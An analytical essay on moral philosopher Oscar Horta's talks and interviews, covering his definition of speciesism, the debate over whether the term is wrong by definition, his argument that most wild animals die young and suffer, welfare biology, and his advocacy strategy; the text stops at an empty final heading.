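# Oscar Horta's talks and interviews on speciesism, wild animals and the future

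## Who Horta is and his interviews on speciesism from 2010

Oscar Horta, born in Vigo in north-western Spain in 1974, is a moral philosopher at the University of Santiago de Compostela and an animal activist. His main subject is speciesism, which he defines as unjustified worse consideration or treatment of those not classified as members of a certain species. He estimates that he has given hundreds of talks. In many of them he also urges people to help animals living in the wild, a cause that remains marginal even among animal advocates.

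Oscar Horta was an activist before he was an academic. He began in the mid-1990s, according to the short biography in *Oscar Horta*, from Sentience Institute, a research group that has him on its advisory board. He was an organiser and spokesman for two Spanish groups, Derechos para los Animales and Alternativa para la Liberación Animal, which later merged. He finished his doctorate, on speciesism as a challenge to bioethics, in 2007, and became a professor at Santiago in 2018. Rozas (2023), in *Otro paso adelante en defensa de los animales*, calls him the most prolific author on animal ethics in the Spanish-speaking world. Horta describes himself as "an animal activist and moral philosopher". A reviewer of his main book, in the University of Copenhagen's *Making a Stand for Animals* (2023), found both roles in it, with the activist provoking the reader and the philosopher supplying the arguments.

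Horta, Daniel Dorado and Leah McKelvie founded the nonprofit Animal Ethics in Oakland, California, in 2012 by most accounts. Horta dates its start to 2013 in *Oscar Horta* (Horta, Morgado and Ludolf, 2026), a March 2026 interview with two Brazilian researchers whose doctoral stays he co-supervised. He said there that its purpose was to work on important matters that other defenders of animals were leaving aside: speciesism itself, wild animals, invertebrates, and animals that will live in the future. The organisation mainly teaches, through courses, talks, films and a website in 15 languages. It has little money, with revenue of about $170,000 in 2025. Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities for donors, listed it as a "Standout Charity" from December 2015 to November 2017, but found its impact hard to measure because its work on attitudes and research may help animals only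 much later.

Horta speaks mostly to two overlapping audiences, animal advocates and effective altruists. The advocates, whom he reaches through their podcasts, websites and conferences, usually campaign against farming and other uses of animals. Effective altruists try to find and do what helps others most with limited resources. Horta asks the advocates to look beyond the animals that humans use, and he can offer effective altruists a very large problem that few people work on, which is the kind they look for.

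### The two Koeder interviews

In September 2010 Christian Koeder, who runs a website with interviews on veganism and animals, asked Horta how animal rights relate to speciesism. Horta argued that a person can support legal rights for animals and still be a speciesist. The rights that campaigners usually demand protect animals from being used, such as in slaughterhouses or laboratories. They don't help an animal whom nobody exploits, and a supporter of such rights may ignore that animal's hunger or injury while thinking it obvious that a human in the same state needs help. Opposition to speciesism is broader because it condemns this unequal concern wherever it occurs. In a later essay for the journal Oxford Public Philosophy, Horta gave the example of a vegan who harms no animals but donates only to help humans, on the ground that members of our own species come first.

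Sophie Grace Chappell, who also defends animals, rejects that order of priority. In *What animal rights advocates get wrong*, she argues that animal rights can do without antispeciesism, and she grounds the value of animals in an ethics of love and attention rather than detached reasoning about discrimination. Her view conflicts with Horta's less than it seems to, since he claimed in 2010 only that support for rights can leave some animals out. But people give love and attention selectively, and often give neither to the animals Horta worries about.

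Koeder interviewed Horta again in November 2018, asking ten questions and warning readers that he disagreed with some of the answers. He first asked whether speciesism is the main reason people eat meat, or just one reason alongside selfishness, laziness, lack of empathy and fear of change. Horta replied that these are all part of one attitude, a lack of concern for certain individuals, rather than separate reasons. He said that people learn from birth that eating animals is fine, and most never think about it again. Still, he considered speciesism "virtually always a part of eating meat", because people who eat animals would almost never want to eat humans.

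That contrast is good evidence that species, or something that goes with it, affects what people are willing to eat. It is weaker evidence that speciesism causes people to eat meat, since someone may have the bias and eat meat chiefly out of habit. Horta's answer does not call speciesism the main reason. In *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, the philosopher François Jaquet (2025) starts from the same contrast and defends it against philosophers who doubt that speciesism explains human conduct. One of them, Shelly Kagan, suspects that people favour persons, meaning beings with certain mental capacities, and not humans as such. Jaquet replies that such challenges lead to implausible empirical predictions. Some psychological findings also lend some support to Horta's view. In studies that researchers described on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, people who scored higher for speciesism were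 more inclined to give to a charity for dogs than to one for pigs, which is hardly what one would expect if they were favouring intelligence. Higher scores also went with lower empathy, as one would expect if the reasons on Koeder's list are connected.

When Koeder asked in 2018 how to convince people who feel nothing at the sight of slaughter, Horta answered that empathy is useful but not necessary. He said he had gone vegan because he found the arguments strong, not out of feeling for animals. The programme notes to *Vol.01 Oscar Horta(西班牙道德哲学家)* (2025), an episode of the Chinese podcast 豆腐国际, begin the story earlier, with fishing and the struggles of the aquatic animals he saw. Both accounts may be true, but the later one gives experience a larger role.

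In the 2018 interview, Horta returned to his main point from 2010, that the consequences of speciesism go beyond exploitation. Asked which topics deserve more attention, he named animals of the future, those in the wild and invertebrates. Earlier in the interview, he had said that the reasons to help someone avoid a harm are just as strong as the reasons not to inflict a similar harm. He does not speak of "moral duties", but on his view, if you think you must not kill for some benefit, you should also think you must save a life at the same cost to yourself. If the reasons are equally strong, neglecting animals in need is as grave as exploiting them. Many philosophers reject this premise and hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. They can still accept what Horta said in 2010, since a person who helps humans but ignores animals in equal need treats them unequally, however strong the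 reasons to help are in general.

### Speciesism and anthropocentrism

In *What Is Speciesism?*, Horta (2010) set out the definition he has used in public ever since. The definition is comparative, so a victim of discrimination need not end up harmed, only worse off than others without justification. In a later essay, he describes donors who give to both Europe and Africa but give Africans less because they think lighter-skinned people matter more. These donors discriminate against the Africans even though the Africans benefit from the donations.

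Horta also distinguishes treating animals differently from treating them unequally. The philosopher Mary Midgley had objected that species, unlike race, tells us what an animal needs, so taking it into account cannot be a prejudice. Horta answered with the example of two patients, one with a liver disease and the other with an equally dangerous heart condition. Equal concern for both requires different treatments. Similarly, taking a fish and a hen seriously includes knowing that the fish needs water and the hen needs dry ground. The victims of speciesism are individuals, not species. When conservationists kill ruddy ducks to stop them from mating with endangered white-headed ducks, they protect a species at the expense of individual animals, which few people would accept if the victims were human.

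On the Sentience Institute podcast, in *Oscar Horta of the University of Santiago de Compostela* (2020), Horta described anthropocentrism as the view that human interests count for more than those of other animals. If that view is unjustified, it is one form of speciesism. Other forms do not involve humans at all, such as favouring dogs over pigs, or pandas over rodents. We cannot tell from the definition of speciesism whether giving humans priority is wrong, just as we cannot tell from the definition of sexism whether it is sexist to offer gynaecological care only to women (it is not, because there is a good reason). Horta therefore needs separate arguments against anthropocentrism.

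Horta defined speciesism in March 2026 much as he had in 2010, with one substantive addition. He told Morgado and Ludolf that speciesism is discrimination against those who do not belong to a certain species or group of species, and that discrimination occurs when someone is treated or considered worse for unjustified reasons, whether by individuals or by social structures. His 2010 paper had analysed speciesism as a prescription about how to consider others. The 2026 definition also covers what institutions do, so changing individual minds could not be the whole remedy.

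### Intelligence, sympathy and power

In the 2026 interview, Horta discussed three common reasons people give for putting humans first: only humans have certain complex cognitive capacities, humans feel sympathy for one another, and humans hold power over other animals. He has two arguments against all three.

The older argument is called species overlap. Defending anthropocentrism requires a criterion that all humans meet and no other animal does. Intelligence fails because some humans have less complex minds than some animals. Sympathy fails because some humans have nobody who cares about them, and power fails because many humans are at the mercy of others. An orphaned baby whom no one looks after lacks all three. So anyone who adopts one of these criteria must either exclude some humans or admit that the criterion was not the real reason for respecting humans.

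A determined opponent can take the first way out and accept that some humans count for less, but few do. More often, opponents say that what matters is belonging to a species whose members typically have the capacity. Horta replies that this begs the question, because it falls back on species membership, which the defence was meant to justify. His reply is rather quick, since defenders of the species norm think that a typical capacity gives some importance to every member of the species, but they need to explain why it should. Jaquet (2024), in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, reaches a similar result without relying on the fact that some humans lack certain capacities. His principle is that a feature can justify only discrimination based on that very feature. If intelligence mattered, we should distinguish between individuals by intelligence rather than by species, even if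 every human were cleverer than every animal.

Horta's second argument is about relevance. When we decide whom to take into account, we are deciding whose good or harm will affect our choices. Horta says this should depend on whether our acts and omissions can affect a being for better or worse. Being clever, well liked or powerful may change how someone can suffer or benefit, but sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, is what makes suffering or benefit possible.

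The argument from relevance gives a plausible answer to who counts morally, but a less complete answer to how much they count. Frauke Albersmeier (2021), in *Speciesism and Speciescentrism*, observes that probably the most widespread view grants some consideration to every sentient being and the most to humans. Someone who holds this view can accept every step of the argument from relevance. To argue against giving humans extra weight, Horta has to rely on the argument from overlap and on an argument from impartiality, for which he cites Jaquet. The latter holds that putting human interests first is biased and that we would not accept it if we thought impartially. Horta illustrates this with a thought experiment, citing Donald VanDeVeer and Mark Rowlands, in which you choose a world knowing that you will live the life of every animal in it, including every human. He thinks no one who considered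 this honestly would choose a world where humans put themselves first. That is hard to dispute because there are so many nonhuman lives, but a critic can reject the thought experiment on the ground that morality does not require us to imagine being an animal such as a shrimp.

The criterion of sentience excludes sponges, which are animals but have no nervous system, and would include a conscious machine. Invertebrates are the hard cases. In 2018 Horta saw strong reasons to regard many, "maybe most", of them as sentient. In 2026 he said that sentience cannot be ruled out in many of them, and that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He then cited the United Kingdom's 2022 law on animal sentience, which covers octopuses and crabs, and scientific declarations that he thinks suggest a consensus. One of these, the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness of 2024, affirms only a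 realistic possibility of consciousness in many invertebrates. That is a reason for caution in how we treat them, but not yet a finding that they feel.

### How wide the word should be

Horta prefers a wide definition of speciesism. On a narrow definition, someone who disregards pigs and says the reason is their lack of intelligence, not their species, is not a speciesist, even if the disregard is unjustified. Horta told his host at the Sentience Institute that this attitude would then need another name, perhaps "intelligentism". He defends the wide definition by a comparison with sexism. Men who want to keep women out of certain jobs because, they claim, women's brains are different and less able are appealing to ability rather than sex, but everybody calls them sexist. Limiting speciesism to disregard based on species itself therefore applies a stricter test when the victims are animals.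 Horta calls this "meta-discrimination", which means treating one form of discrimination as less serious than another. He has used the comparison elsewhere with physical strength in place of intelligence, and the Berggruen Institute's *a reflection on speciesism* reports the same argument from one of his talks.

Horta was more guarded in the 2010 paper, where he called the argument for the narrowest definition "sound" and argued against that definition on pragmatic grounds, chiefly that using "speciesism" so narrowly would not match how people already use "racism" and "sexism". Under a similarly narrow definition of "racism", a Ku Klux Klan member who despised other groups for their supposedly less developed culture would not be a racist.

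Albersmeier, whom Horta named on the podcast as an ally in this dispute, points out that the comparison persuades only those who already think that favouring humans resembles sexism. And if someone held that opposable thumbs were necessary for moral consideration, they would be mistaken about the moral importance of thumbs, so it is unclear why the mistake should be called speciesism. Albersmeier answers that the label fits when a prior commitment to favouring some species explains why the person picked that criterion. This solves the problem, but the charge of speciesism now includes a claim about where a view came from, so an honest mistake, free of bias at every level, would not count as speciesism. Horta's podcast version, which looks mainly at who loses out, requires no evidence about a view's origin.

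The breadth of the definition also affects Horta's answer to Koeder about meat. If "speciesism" covers unjustified appeals to intelligence, then the kind of meat-eater Kagan describes, who cares about minds and not species, is not a counterexample to that answer.

### Whether speciesism is wrong by definition

The other half of the dispute concerns the word "unjustified". In *Is Speciesism Wrong by Definition?* (2019), Jaquet objects that Horta's account rules out substantive debate about whether speciesism is justified, just as nobody can debate whether murder is legal. He argues from philosophers' writings that they do not in fact use "speciesism" for something wrong by definition. He also argues that they should not, given what the concept does in philosophical and public debate, and by analogy with racism. He thinks the word should simply describe a way of treating or regarding others,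 leaving whether it is wrong open to argument.

Jaquet has a strong case about how the word is used. Carl Cohen, a defender of animal experiments, wrote "I am a speciesist" in 1986 without meaning that he was prejudiced. Even Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most to spread the term, has defined it both as a bias and, more neutrally, as a view. Albersmeier grants that both sides now commonly use the word neutrally, but points out that Richard Ryder, who coined it, meant a prejudice.

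What "speciesism" ought to mean is more open. Horta had already answered part of the objection in 2010. People who think human priority is justified can accept his definition and say that human priority is not speciesist. The disagreement is then about whether human priority is speciesist, just as lawyers who agree that murder is illegal still argue over whether a given killing was murder. Albersmeier adds that a neutral definition would take away a term people need. Nearly everyone, including people who rank humans higher, thinks that some treatment of animals is wrong, and they need a word for the bias behind it. Those who want a neutral label can use a new one, "speciescentrism", for any position that gives moral relevance to species membership. Albersmeier also notes that self-declared racists have not persuaded the rest of us to make "racism" neutral. In *Speciesism*, Catia Faria (2023)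 likewise reserves the word for unjustified cases, deliberately choosing the concept she thinks best serves antispeciesist theory.

Using "speciesism" and "anthropocentrism" as separate terms would meet most of Jaquet's worry, provided speakers keep them distinct. Confusing them is a greater danger in a lecture than in a journal article. Listeners who hear speciesism defined as unjustified discrimination will readily agree that it is wrong. But they haven't agreed to anything about pigs or fish until the speaker also shows that putting humans first is a case of speciesism. Under Jaquet's usage, Horta would have to argue that speciesism is wrong, while under his own he has to argue that anthropocentrism is speciesist. Either way, the conclusion depends on the arguments from overlap, relevance and impartiality.

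## The 2018 EA Global talk and the argument from early death

In 2018 Horta made the case for wild animals to effective altruists in London, at their conference series EA Global. He began the talk, *Promoting Welfare Biology as the Study of Wild Animal Suffering*, by asking everyone to think of the first wild animal that came to mind, and said he would come back to it later.

He turned first to what he calls the idyllic view of nature, the belief that wild animals generally live good lives. He joked that nobody imagines the animals gather in the evening to sing songs. In *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* (2010), which contains the fullest version of his argument, he had noted that people who hold this view know that animals starve, fall ill and kill each other, but don't conclude that nature is an unhappy place. In London he described the hardships animals face, from extreme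 weather and hunger to parasites, injuries and long diseases. He said that a wounded animal can't go to a health centre for antibiotics, and that it is a mistake to think animals are used to all this.

Horta then returned to the experiment and asked for a show of hands. Many people had thought of a mammal and a couple of a bird. A reptile, an amphibian and a fish got one hand each, and a few people had pictured an invertebrate, which Horta welcomed as progress. Only one person had thought of a baby or very young animal. Most animals die young, so anyone who pictured an adult deer had pictured a rare survivor.

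Horta next described the help that some wild animals already get. Much of it goes to individual animals, such as a fawn trapped on a frozen lake or an orphaned rhino in a rescue centre. Feeding stations help more animals in hard winters, though the people who run them usually want to conserve a population or keep it there for tourists. His main example was vaccination, which he illustrated with a 1988 paper on rabies in wild animals. Vaccinators hide the dose in a biscuit that smells and tastes good to the animals, then scatter the biscuits from helicopters or leave them in dispensers that release one at a time. He said this has eliminated rabies from many countries, including some in northern Europe, and from large areas of North America.

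People vaccinate wild animals mainly to protect themselves and their domestic animals. Horta argued that thousands of wild animals benefit anyway, and that people who cared about those animals could do far more. The example is good evidence that it is possible to help animals in the wild. It doesn't show how a whole population fares afterwards, because no one running a rabies programme has had much reason to find out.

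### What welfare biology would add

As a practical step, the talk proposed a new science, welfare biology, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had first suggested in 1995. Horta described it as the study of how animals feel in all kinds of situations, including in the wild. In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, Groff and Ng (2019) list Ng's three questions for the field: which animals can fare well or badly, whether they fare well on balance, and how people can improve their welfare.

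Several existing fields overlap with welfare biology. Animal welfare scientists mostly study animals that humans use, and those who specialise in wild animals look at captive ones or at the effects of hunting and fishing. Compassionate conservationists try to protect species and ecosystems without harming individuals. Ecologists study how populations grow and who eats whom, but not what any of it is like for the animals. If a deer population went through a hard winter, an ecologist could estimate how many fawns died, a welfare scientist could judge how badly a starving fawn feels, and a compassionate conservationist might oppose a cull. A welfare biologist would combine the death rates with the evidence about starvation to ask how much suffering the winter caused, and whether extra food would have reduced it or only moved it to the following year.

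Veit and Browning (2021), in *Extending animal welfare science to include wild animals*, agree that wild animal welfare needs scientific study but think this requires only extending animal welfare science, not creating a new discipline. The disagreement is partly about labels, since Horta wanted welfare biology to include animal welfare science. But he also wanted biologists to compare whole ecosystems by the amount of suffering in them, and methods for assessing one caged hen at a time would have to be extended considerably to do that.

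### The argument step by step

Horta begins his case for the scale of the problem with the number of offspring animals have. Rodents can have hundreds, other animals have thousands, and some have millions. If a population is stable, each parent leaves on average one descendant who reaches maturity. So if a pair produces 1,000 eggs in a lifetime, two survive to adulthood and the other 998 die before then. Even if the population doubled in a generation, 996 would die before maturity.

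In the 2010 paper he introduced this step with the Verhulst equation for population growth, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the size of the population. He took r to express how many offspring the animals have and K to determine how many of those survive. This overinterprets the symbols, since r is a net rate of growth and K is the largest population an environment can support. The talk left out the equation, which the argument didn't need.

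The number of early deaths does not by itself show that most sentient animals have bad lives. Horta's argument also requires that many of the young become sentient before they die, that their deaths usually hurt, and that they enjoyed too little beforehand to make up for it. In London he concentrated on how they die. Many never find any food, others freeze, and predators eat others alive. In 2010 he argued that they enjoy little because they hardly have time to.

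The proportion of sentient animals that die early depends on how many of the young live long enough to become sentient. Suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate for any species, that two of 1,000 young survive to adulthood. If all 1,000 become sentient, 998 of them die early. If only 100 become sentient, 98 of them die early, so the proportion hardly changes, although far fewer animals can suffer. But if only three become sentient, and two of those grow up, most sentient animals reach adulthood.

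Horta accepted this reasoning in 2020, in the first of his two episodes of the Sentience Institute podcast. He said that if the vast majority of a species died before becoming sentient, its situation would resemble that of animals with few offspring, and wellbeing might well prevail. But he thought that many animals are already sentient when they hatch or are born. He gave the example of a population whose members lay a million eggs, of which 800,000 produce sentient animals and two produce survivors. He also pointed out that some dangers come later, when sentience is no longer in doubt. For example, a young bird leaving the nest for the first time may fall, injure itself and starve on the ground.

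Even if most sentient animals have bad lives, it doesn't follow that nature contains more suffering than enjoyment. Ninety-eight short, bad lives could contain less suffering than two long, good ones contain enjoyment. Horta tried to address this in 2010 by estimating the suffering of young Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine. He assumed a million adults and two million eggs per adult, which is generous because only females lay eggs. He gave each egg a one-in-ten chance of becoming a young fish, put the probability that young cod are sentient at one in ten, and supposed that each suffers for ten seconds before it dies. This gives 200 billion seconds, or more than 6,300 years, of expected suffering every time the cod reproduce. Horta called his assumptions extremely conservative. But he estimated only the suffering, and the million adults may also have had some enjoyment during the year.

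### The audience's questions

One listener in London asked whether we should care about the extinction of animals as we do about human extinction. Horta answered that people who care about animals themselves aren't really concerned with species. He said many effective altruists would probably welcome it if more caring and intelligent beings with better aims somehow replaced humans, so in our own case too we care about individuals. His answer leaves out a common reason for fearing human extinction, which is that nobody would replace us and many good lives would never happen. If that is what makes extinction bad, then whether the loss of an animal species is bad depends on how good those animals' lives would have been. According to the argument from early death, most of them would not have been good.

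Another listener asked whether vaccinated animals would just die of something else. Horta replied that some ways of dying are much worse than others, and that preventing a disease that causes terrible suffering is worthwhile even if the animal later dies of another cause. He answered the question for the vaccinated animal, but didn't address the possibility that more survivors will mean more hunger. On the podcast, he said that helping a population may let it grow and only postpone the problem, and suggested combining such help with contraception.

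In London he moved from single diseases to what he considered the larger opportunity of learning which ecosystems contain less suffering. He gave the example of elephants, which eat huge amounts of vegetation. Without them, tiny invertebrates with many offspring would eat it, slightly larger ones would eat those, and so on up a long food chain with much suffering in it. Conserving elephants might therefore reduce suffering among animals that few people think about.

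Horta was more cautious about the idea in 2020, saying that it holds only at first sight and that some unknown factor might change the result. Elephants also produce a great deal of dung, which feeds insects, so we can't settle the matter just by looking at how much they eat. But he rejected the suggestion that changing an ecosystem in this way amounts to killing the animals who become rarer. Of the 800,000 sentient young in his example, 799,998 die anyway. If the population halves, one more dies in that generation, and afterwards there are far fewer young to die.

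In the last question, a listener asked whether welfare biologists would study almost only mammals and birds. Horta expected them to start with vertebrates and hoped that this would earn the field enough respect to move on to other animals. That order is convenient for scientists but fits poorly with his argument, which applies most clearly to fish, amphibians and invertebrates. *The scope of wild animal welfare science*, from Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that supports such research, bears out the listener's concern. It describes research on most invertebrates as much less tractable than research on other groups, and leaves the study of their sentience largely to other scientists.

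The talk's transcript was posted in February 2019 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. About six years later it still had no comments, according to the forum's *Wild animal welfare* page, which lists posts.

### What Horta revised in 2020

In his 2010 paper, Horta used the term r-selection for having very many offspring and K-selection for having few and caring for them. On the Sentience Institute podcast, he said he regretted using these terms because biologists had made them part of a wider theory that made false predictions about other features of animals' lives, and listeners might think he endorsed it. His host, Jamie Harris, said the terms had changed his own intuitions about wild animals. Horta agreed that they were rhetorically powerful but no longer recommended them, and preferred to talk about how many offspring animals have. He had not used them in his London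 talk. He also stressed that species differ by degrees, and that even some invertebrates, such as dung beetles, lay few eggs.

Horta's confidence in the argument changed more than the terms he used to make it. In his 2010 paper, he concluded that suffering "vastly outweighs" happiness for animals who die soon after they come into existence, and that the evidence left "little room for manoeuvre" about nature as a whole. In 2020 he called the assumption behind the argument speculative, because it means inferring how good or bad lives are from how many animals die young, but he defended the inference as the best method available. When Harris asked whether there was a more tangible measure, Horta said there wasn't. Scientists have proposed ways to score the welfare of captive animals, but these are controversial and hard to apply in the wild. They are also limited to individuals, and nobody has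 a good way to add up the welfare of a population, let alone an ecosystem.

He also separated two claims that the 2010 paper had treated as one. He thought it very likely that most wild animals have lives with more suffering than wellbeing. He also believed that total suffering exceeds total wellbeing, but found the evidence for this less decisive, since animals with good lives tend to live longer. In *Promoting Welfare Biology as the Study of Wild Animal Suffering* (2019), which announced the London talk, his own organisation, Animal Ethics, had promised an explanation of why suffering "almost certainly prevails in nature", a claim about totals that Horta had not made on stage.

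### Ng's model and its correction

Between the talk and the podcast, the argument lost one of its academic supports, Ng's 1995 paper. The paper contained an economic model of how evolution produces feelings. In the model, animals that reproduce enjoy themselves, animals that fail to reproduce suffer, and both feelings use the body's resources. Natural selection favours the largest contrast between the two feelings for a given amount of resources. If n animals fail for every one that succeeds, making failure painful takes more resources than making success equally pleasant, because n animals suffer for every one that enjoys itself. Each of them therefore suffers less than the successful animal enjoys itself. Ng concluded that total suffering would still exceed total enjoyment.

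Groff and Ng showed that this doesn't follow, because the result depends on how quickly the returns diminish as the body puts more resources into a feeling. Suppose that the amount of feeling is proportional to those resources raised to the power ¾. If there are n failures per success, the enjoyment of one successful animal then equals n³ times the suffering of one failure. With ten failures per success, that is 1,000 units of enjoyment against 10 of suffering. With a power of ⅓, it is about 3 units of enjoyment against 10 of suffering, and at exactly ½ the two totals are equal. Since nobody knows the real relationship, Groff and Ng recommend agnosticism. They name Horta among the writers who had relied on the original paper. In *How much do wild animals suffer*, a blog post about the correction, Freitas-Groff (2019) adds that writers often cite several sources for the predominance of suffering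 that all lead back to Ng. He also says that the new paper doesn't show that enjoyment predominates.

Horta told Harris that the problem was less the mathematics than the assumption that suffering and pleasure are equally easy to produce. In our own lives, he said, suffering comes much more easily than pleasure. This is a fair challenge to the model, but human experience is weak evidence about a newly hatched cod. A reader commenting on *Most Animals Have Bad Lives*, a 2025 blog post by the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog that restates the argument from early death, suggested that for an animal with thousands of offspring and a tiny chance of breeding, a single good meal might be worth a high risk of losing a limb. Its pleasures might then be stronger, relative to its pains, than ours.

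The count of early deaths doesn't depend on Ng's equations, but the corrected model casts doubt on the assumption that each early death involves a lot of suffering, because it implies that animals suffer less in species where nearly all of them fail. The general idea is that intense suffering is wasted on an animal that can hardly avoid its fate, so evolution should have reduced it. Gloor (2026) calls this the "Evening Out Argument" in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* and rejects it. One reason for doubt is that the few survivors carry much the same genes as the many who die, so if pain helps those few to escape, selection can preserve it in all of them. Gloor warns against making too much of the correction, as some people had made too much of Ng's original result, and thinks we would learn more by studying the lives of representative animals.

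### Short bad lives and long good ones

The broadest challenge to Horta comes from two philosophers who also want to help wild animals, Browning and Veit (2023). In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, they say that critics of the idyllic view have replaced it with an equally unproven "hellish" one. They argue that predators usually kill quickly and that fear may dull the pain. Rats exposed to cats became less sensitive to painful stimuli, and a drug that blocks opioids reversed the effect. They also think writers overlook ordinary pleasures such as eating, resting, playing and exploring, which even a short life may include.

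These points apply to some deaths more than others. Shock may spare an animal pain when a predator catches it, but we can infer little from the rat experiments about starvation or cold, and a hatchling that never finds food gets no pleasure from eating. Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Most Animals Have Bad Lives* that an animal who lives for a week and then starves is very unlikely to have enjoyed enough to make up for it. Even if that is right, a very short life contains little of anything, so, as Browning and Veit argue, it adds little to the total.

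Browning and Veit test this on Horta's cod example. Using his probabilities and his assumption of ten seconds of suffering each, two million eggs produce 200,000 seconds of suffering, or about 2.3 days. The two survivors live for around 16 years each. Even if the suffering has the maximum intensity of 100 and the adults' lives are barely good, at 0.1, total enjoyment still exceeds total suffering. Browning and Veit put the ratio at more than eight to one, though their figures give about five to one.

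But Horta's two million was the number of eggs laid each time, and cod spawn repeatedly. If a female laid that many in each of ten years, suffering would be about twice as great as enjoyment on the same scale. If adult cod had slightly bad lives instead of slightly good ones, their lives wouldn't offset any of the suffering. Browning and Veit have shown that many early deaths don't guarantee a predominance of suffering. Neither they nor Horta can say whether suffering or enjoyment predominates for cod, because the answer depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Michael Plant (2016), in *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, doubts that anyone can show which predominates for wild animals in general. Browning and Veit are more hopeful and call for better measurements.

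Much of what Horta wants doesn't depend on whether suffering outweighs happiness in nature. He told Harris that, as an egalitarian, he would be very concerned even if only a minority of wild animals had terrible lives, and Browning and Veit agree that nature contains a great deal of suffering either way. Vaccinating animals against a horrible disease can be worthwhile on either view. The elephant proposal is different because it changes which animals will exist. If the invertebrates that elephants displace would have had good lives, having fewer of them is a loss, and Horta's reason for favouring elephants could count against the proposal.

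## The 2020 podcast and how to persuade audiences

Horta's second episode of the Sentience Institute podcast came out on 18 December 2020. The first had covered whether people should help wild animals. Jamie Harris now asked him how advocates could win support for doing so, starting with the word "speciesism".

### Attitudes before behaviour

Horta said it was a shame that animal advocates seldom use the word "speciesism". He expects challenging speciesism to achieve far more in the long run than challenging particular speciesist practices. He therefore cares more about spreading certain ideas than about changing people's behaviour in the short term, even if that change would spare some animals next year.

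Harris objected that the concept is broad and abstract and doesn't tell anyone what to do. He mentioned an Animal Ethics leaflet that advises readers not to support animal exploitation, to learn about veganism and to spread concern for wild animals, and said this advice seemed amorphous to him. Horta replied that "animal rights" and "animal advocacy" are just as abstract, and that veganism is a fairly concrete request. He added that advocates could continue similar work and explain it differently. Harris accepted this, but said that it then matters how memorable the concept is and how much it resonates with people.

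In his September 2025 interview with 豆腐国际, Horta defended the same priority by comparing two outcomes. In the first, ten people give up animal products for good, for reasons unrelated to animals, such as health. In the second, ten others reject speciesism but go on eating animals, perhaps because they lack the willpower to stop. Horta said we should prefer the first outcome if the world were to end in two months. Since it won't, he said, we should prefer the second, because these people will talk to others, some of whom may stop eating animals. He likened this to a snowball and called the first outcome a dead end.

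The example depends on how many people each convinced person goes on to convince. Horta gave no figures, but if, for illustration, the average is one half and the new converts do equally well, the ten convinced people become 20. If one in five of them eventually stops eating animals, that makes four people, fewer than the ten who stopped for their health. If the average is 0.9, the total grows to 100 and 20 people stop. Horta also assumed that the ten who stopped for their health influence nobody, though they too will cook for friends and buy vegan food, and that the ten who were convinced stay convinced while acting against their convictions at every meal.

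But Horta wants to change more than people's diets. Someone who rejects speciesism may also support helping wild animals, while someone who gives up meat for their health has no new reason to. This is probably the better argument for his choice, and it doesn't depend on a snowball effect.

An essay in The Psychologist defends the opposite strategy. Its author calls it "idealistic" to insist that people do the right thing for the right reasons, and thinks the movement needs to be very pragmatic because society depends so heavily on using animals. Horta thinks a movement can choose its strategy. He told his Chinese hosts that the idea of "speciesism" is familiar in the French- and Spanish-speaking worlds, while English-speaking advocates put more stress on factory farming and diet. He considers the English-speaking approach worse overall, but he didn't compare what the two approaches had achieved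 for animals.

### What audiences accept

Horta's evidence comes from his own lectures, perhaps hundreds of them, to university audiences, teenagers and others. He told Harris that when he began with the arguments against speciesism, most people accepted them, and the objections came when he moved on to the case against exploiting animals. When he began with the case against exploitation, people also raised many objections to the arguments against speciesism. He called this "anecdotal evidence".

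Others have given it more weight. The writer Magnus Vinding sat on a panel with Horta about whether advocates should focus on veganism or antispeciesism. In his notes on that discussion, *Notes on the Utility of Anti-Speciesist Advocacy*, Vinding (2017) cites surveys Horta conducted after his talks as a tentative reason to think people are receptive. In *Animal Advocates Should Focus On Antispeciesism, Not Veganism*, Vinding (2020) again appeals to Horta's experience to counter the suspicion that the concept is too advanced for the public.

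Horta says that listeners to both kinds of talk object once he asks them to stop eating animals. Starting with speciesism may therefore get people to accept a principle before they see what they would have to give up. That could still be useful if they go on accepting the principle. But the objections also suggest that eating animals gives people a motive to resist the argument. If so, the ten who gave up meat for their health might be unusually easy to convince.

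To test this properly, researchers would have to randomly assign listeners to hear the two arguments in one order or the other, or a talk about compassion or an unrelated subject. They would ask everyone the same questions anonymously before the talk, just after it and some months later. To test the snowball, they would also have to find out whether the listeners had convinced anyone else. Schools would be a good place to start. Faunalytics' *Teen Attitudes And Ethics On Animal Experimentation* describes an Austrian study of 72 pupils, in which researchers split one class in each of three schools and gave half of each class a four-hour workshop on animal ethics.

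Nobody seems to have run that test on Horta's lectures, but there is some evidence about related messages. In 2016 the campaign group Vegan Outreach compared four booklets, one of which made the case against speciesism. Vinding reports that readers of all four cut their consumption of animal products, and that the booklet on speciesism did best, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. So there was no sign that the abstract argument against speciesism hurt the practical goal of reducing consumption.

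Faunalytics' *What Are Effective Interventions To Shift Speciesist Attitudes And Behaviors?* summarises two later experiments that are less encouraging for Horta. Researchers showed people a video of drawings in which humans and animals had swapped roles. In both experiments, the first with 231 students and the second with 399 adults, viewers reported stronger intentions to reduce the harm they did to animals than a control group did. But they scored no lower on a scale of speciesist attitudes and were no more willing to sign an animal rights petition. Horta wants attitudes to change first, but here intentions changed without them. His lectures might do better, since the drawings were a poor substitute for an argument.

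Animal Think Tank's *Why does comparing speciesism to human oppression shut people down?* reports on focus groups that bear more directly on how Horta explains the word. Participants rejected a comparison between speciesism and racism or sexism. One called it "outlandish", and another took it to suggest that anyone who eats meat might also be racist. Minutes later, when the researchers raised the psychological harm that confined animals suffer, members of the same group began to reflect on their own conduct. We can't tell from a few remarks how common such reactions are, and these people had heard a short prompt, not a lecture. But comparisons with racism and sexism are central to Horta's explanation of speciesism. He had told Harris that he hadn't tried talking only about compassion or moral consideration, because he believed such a message had much less potential in the long term.

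### Talking about wild animals

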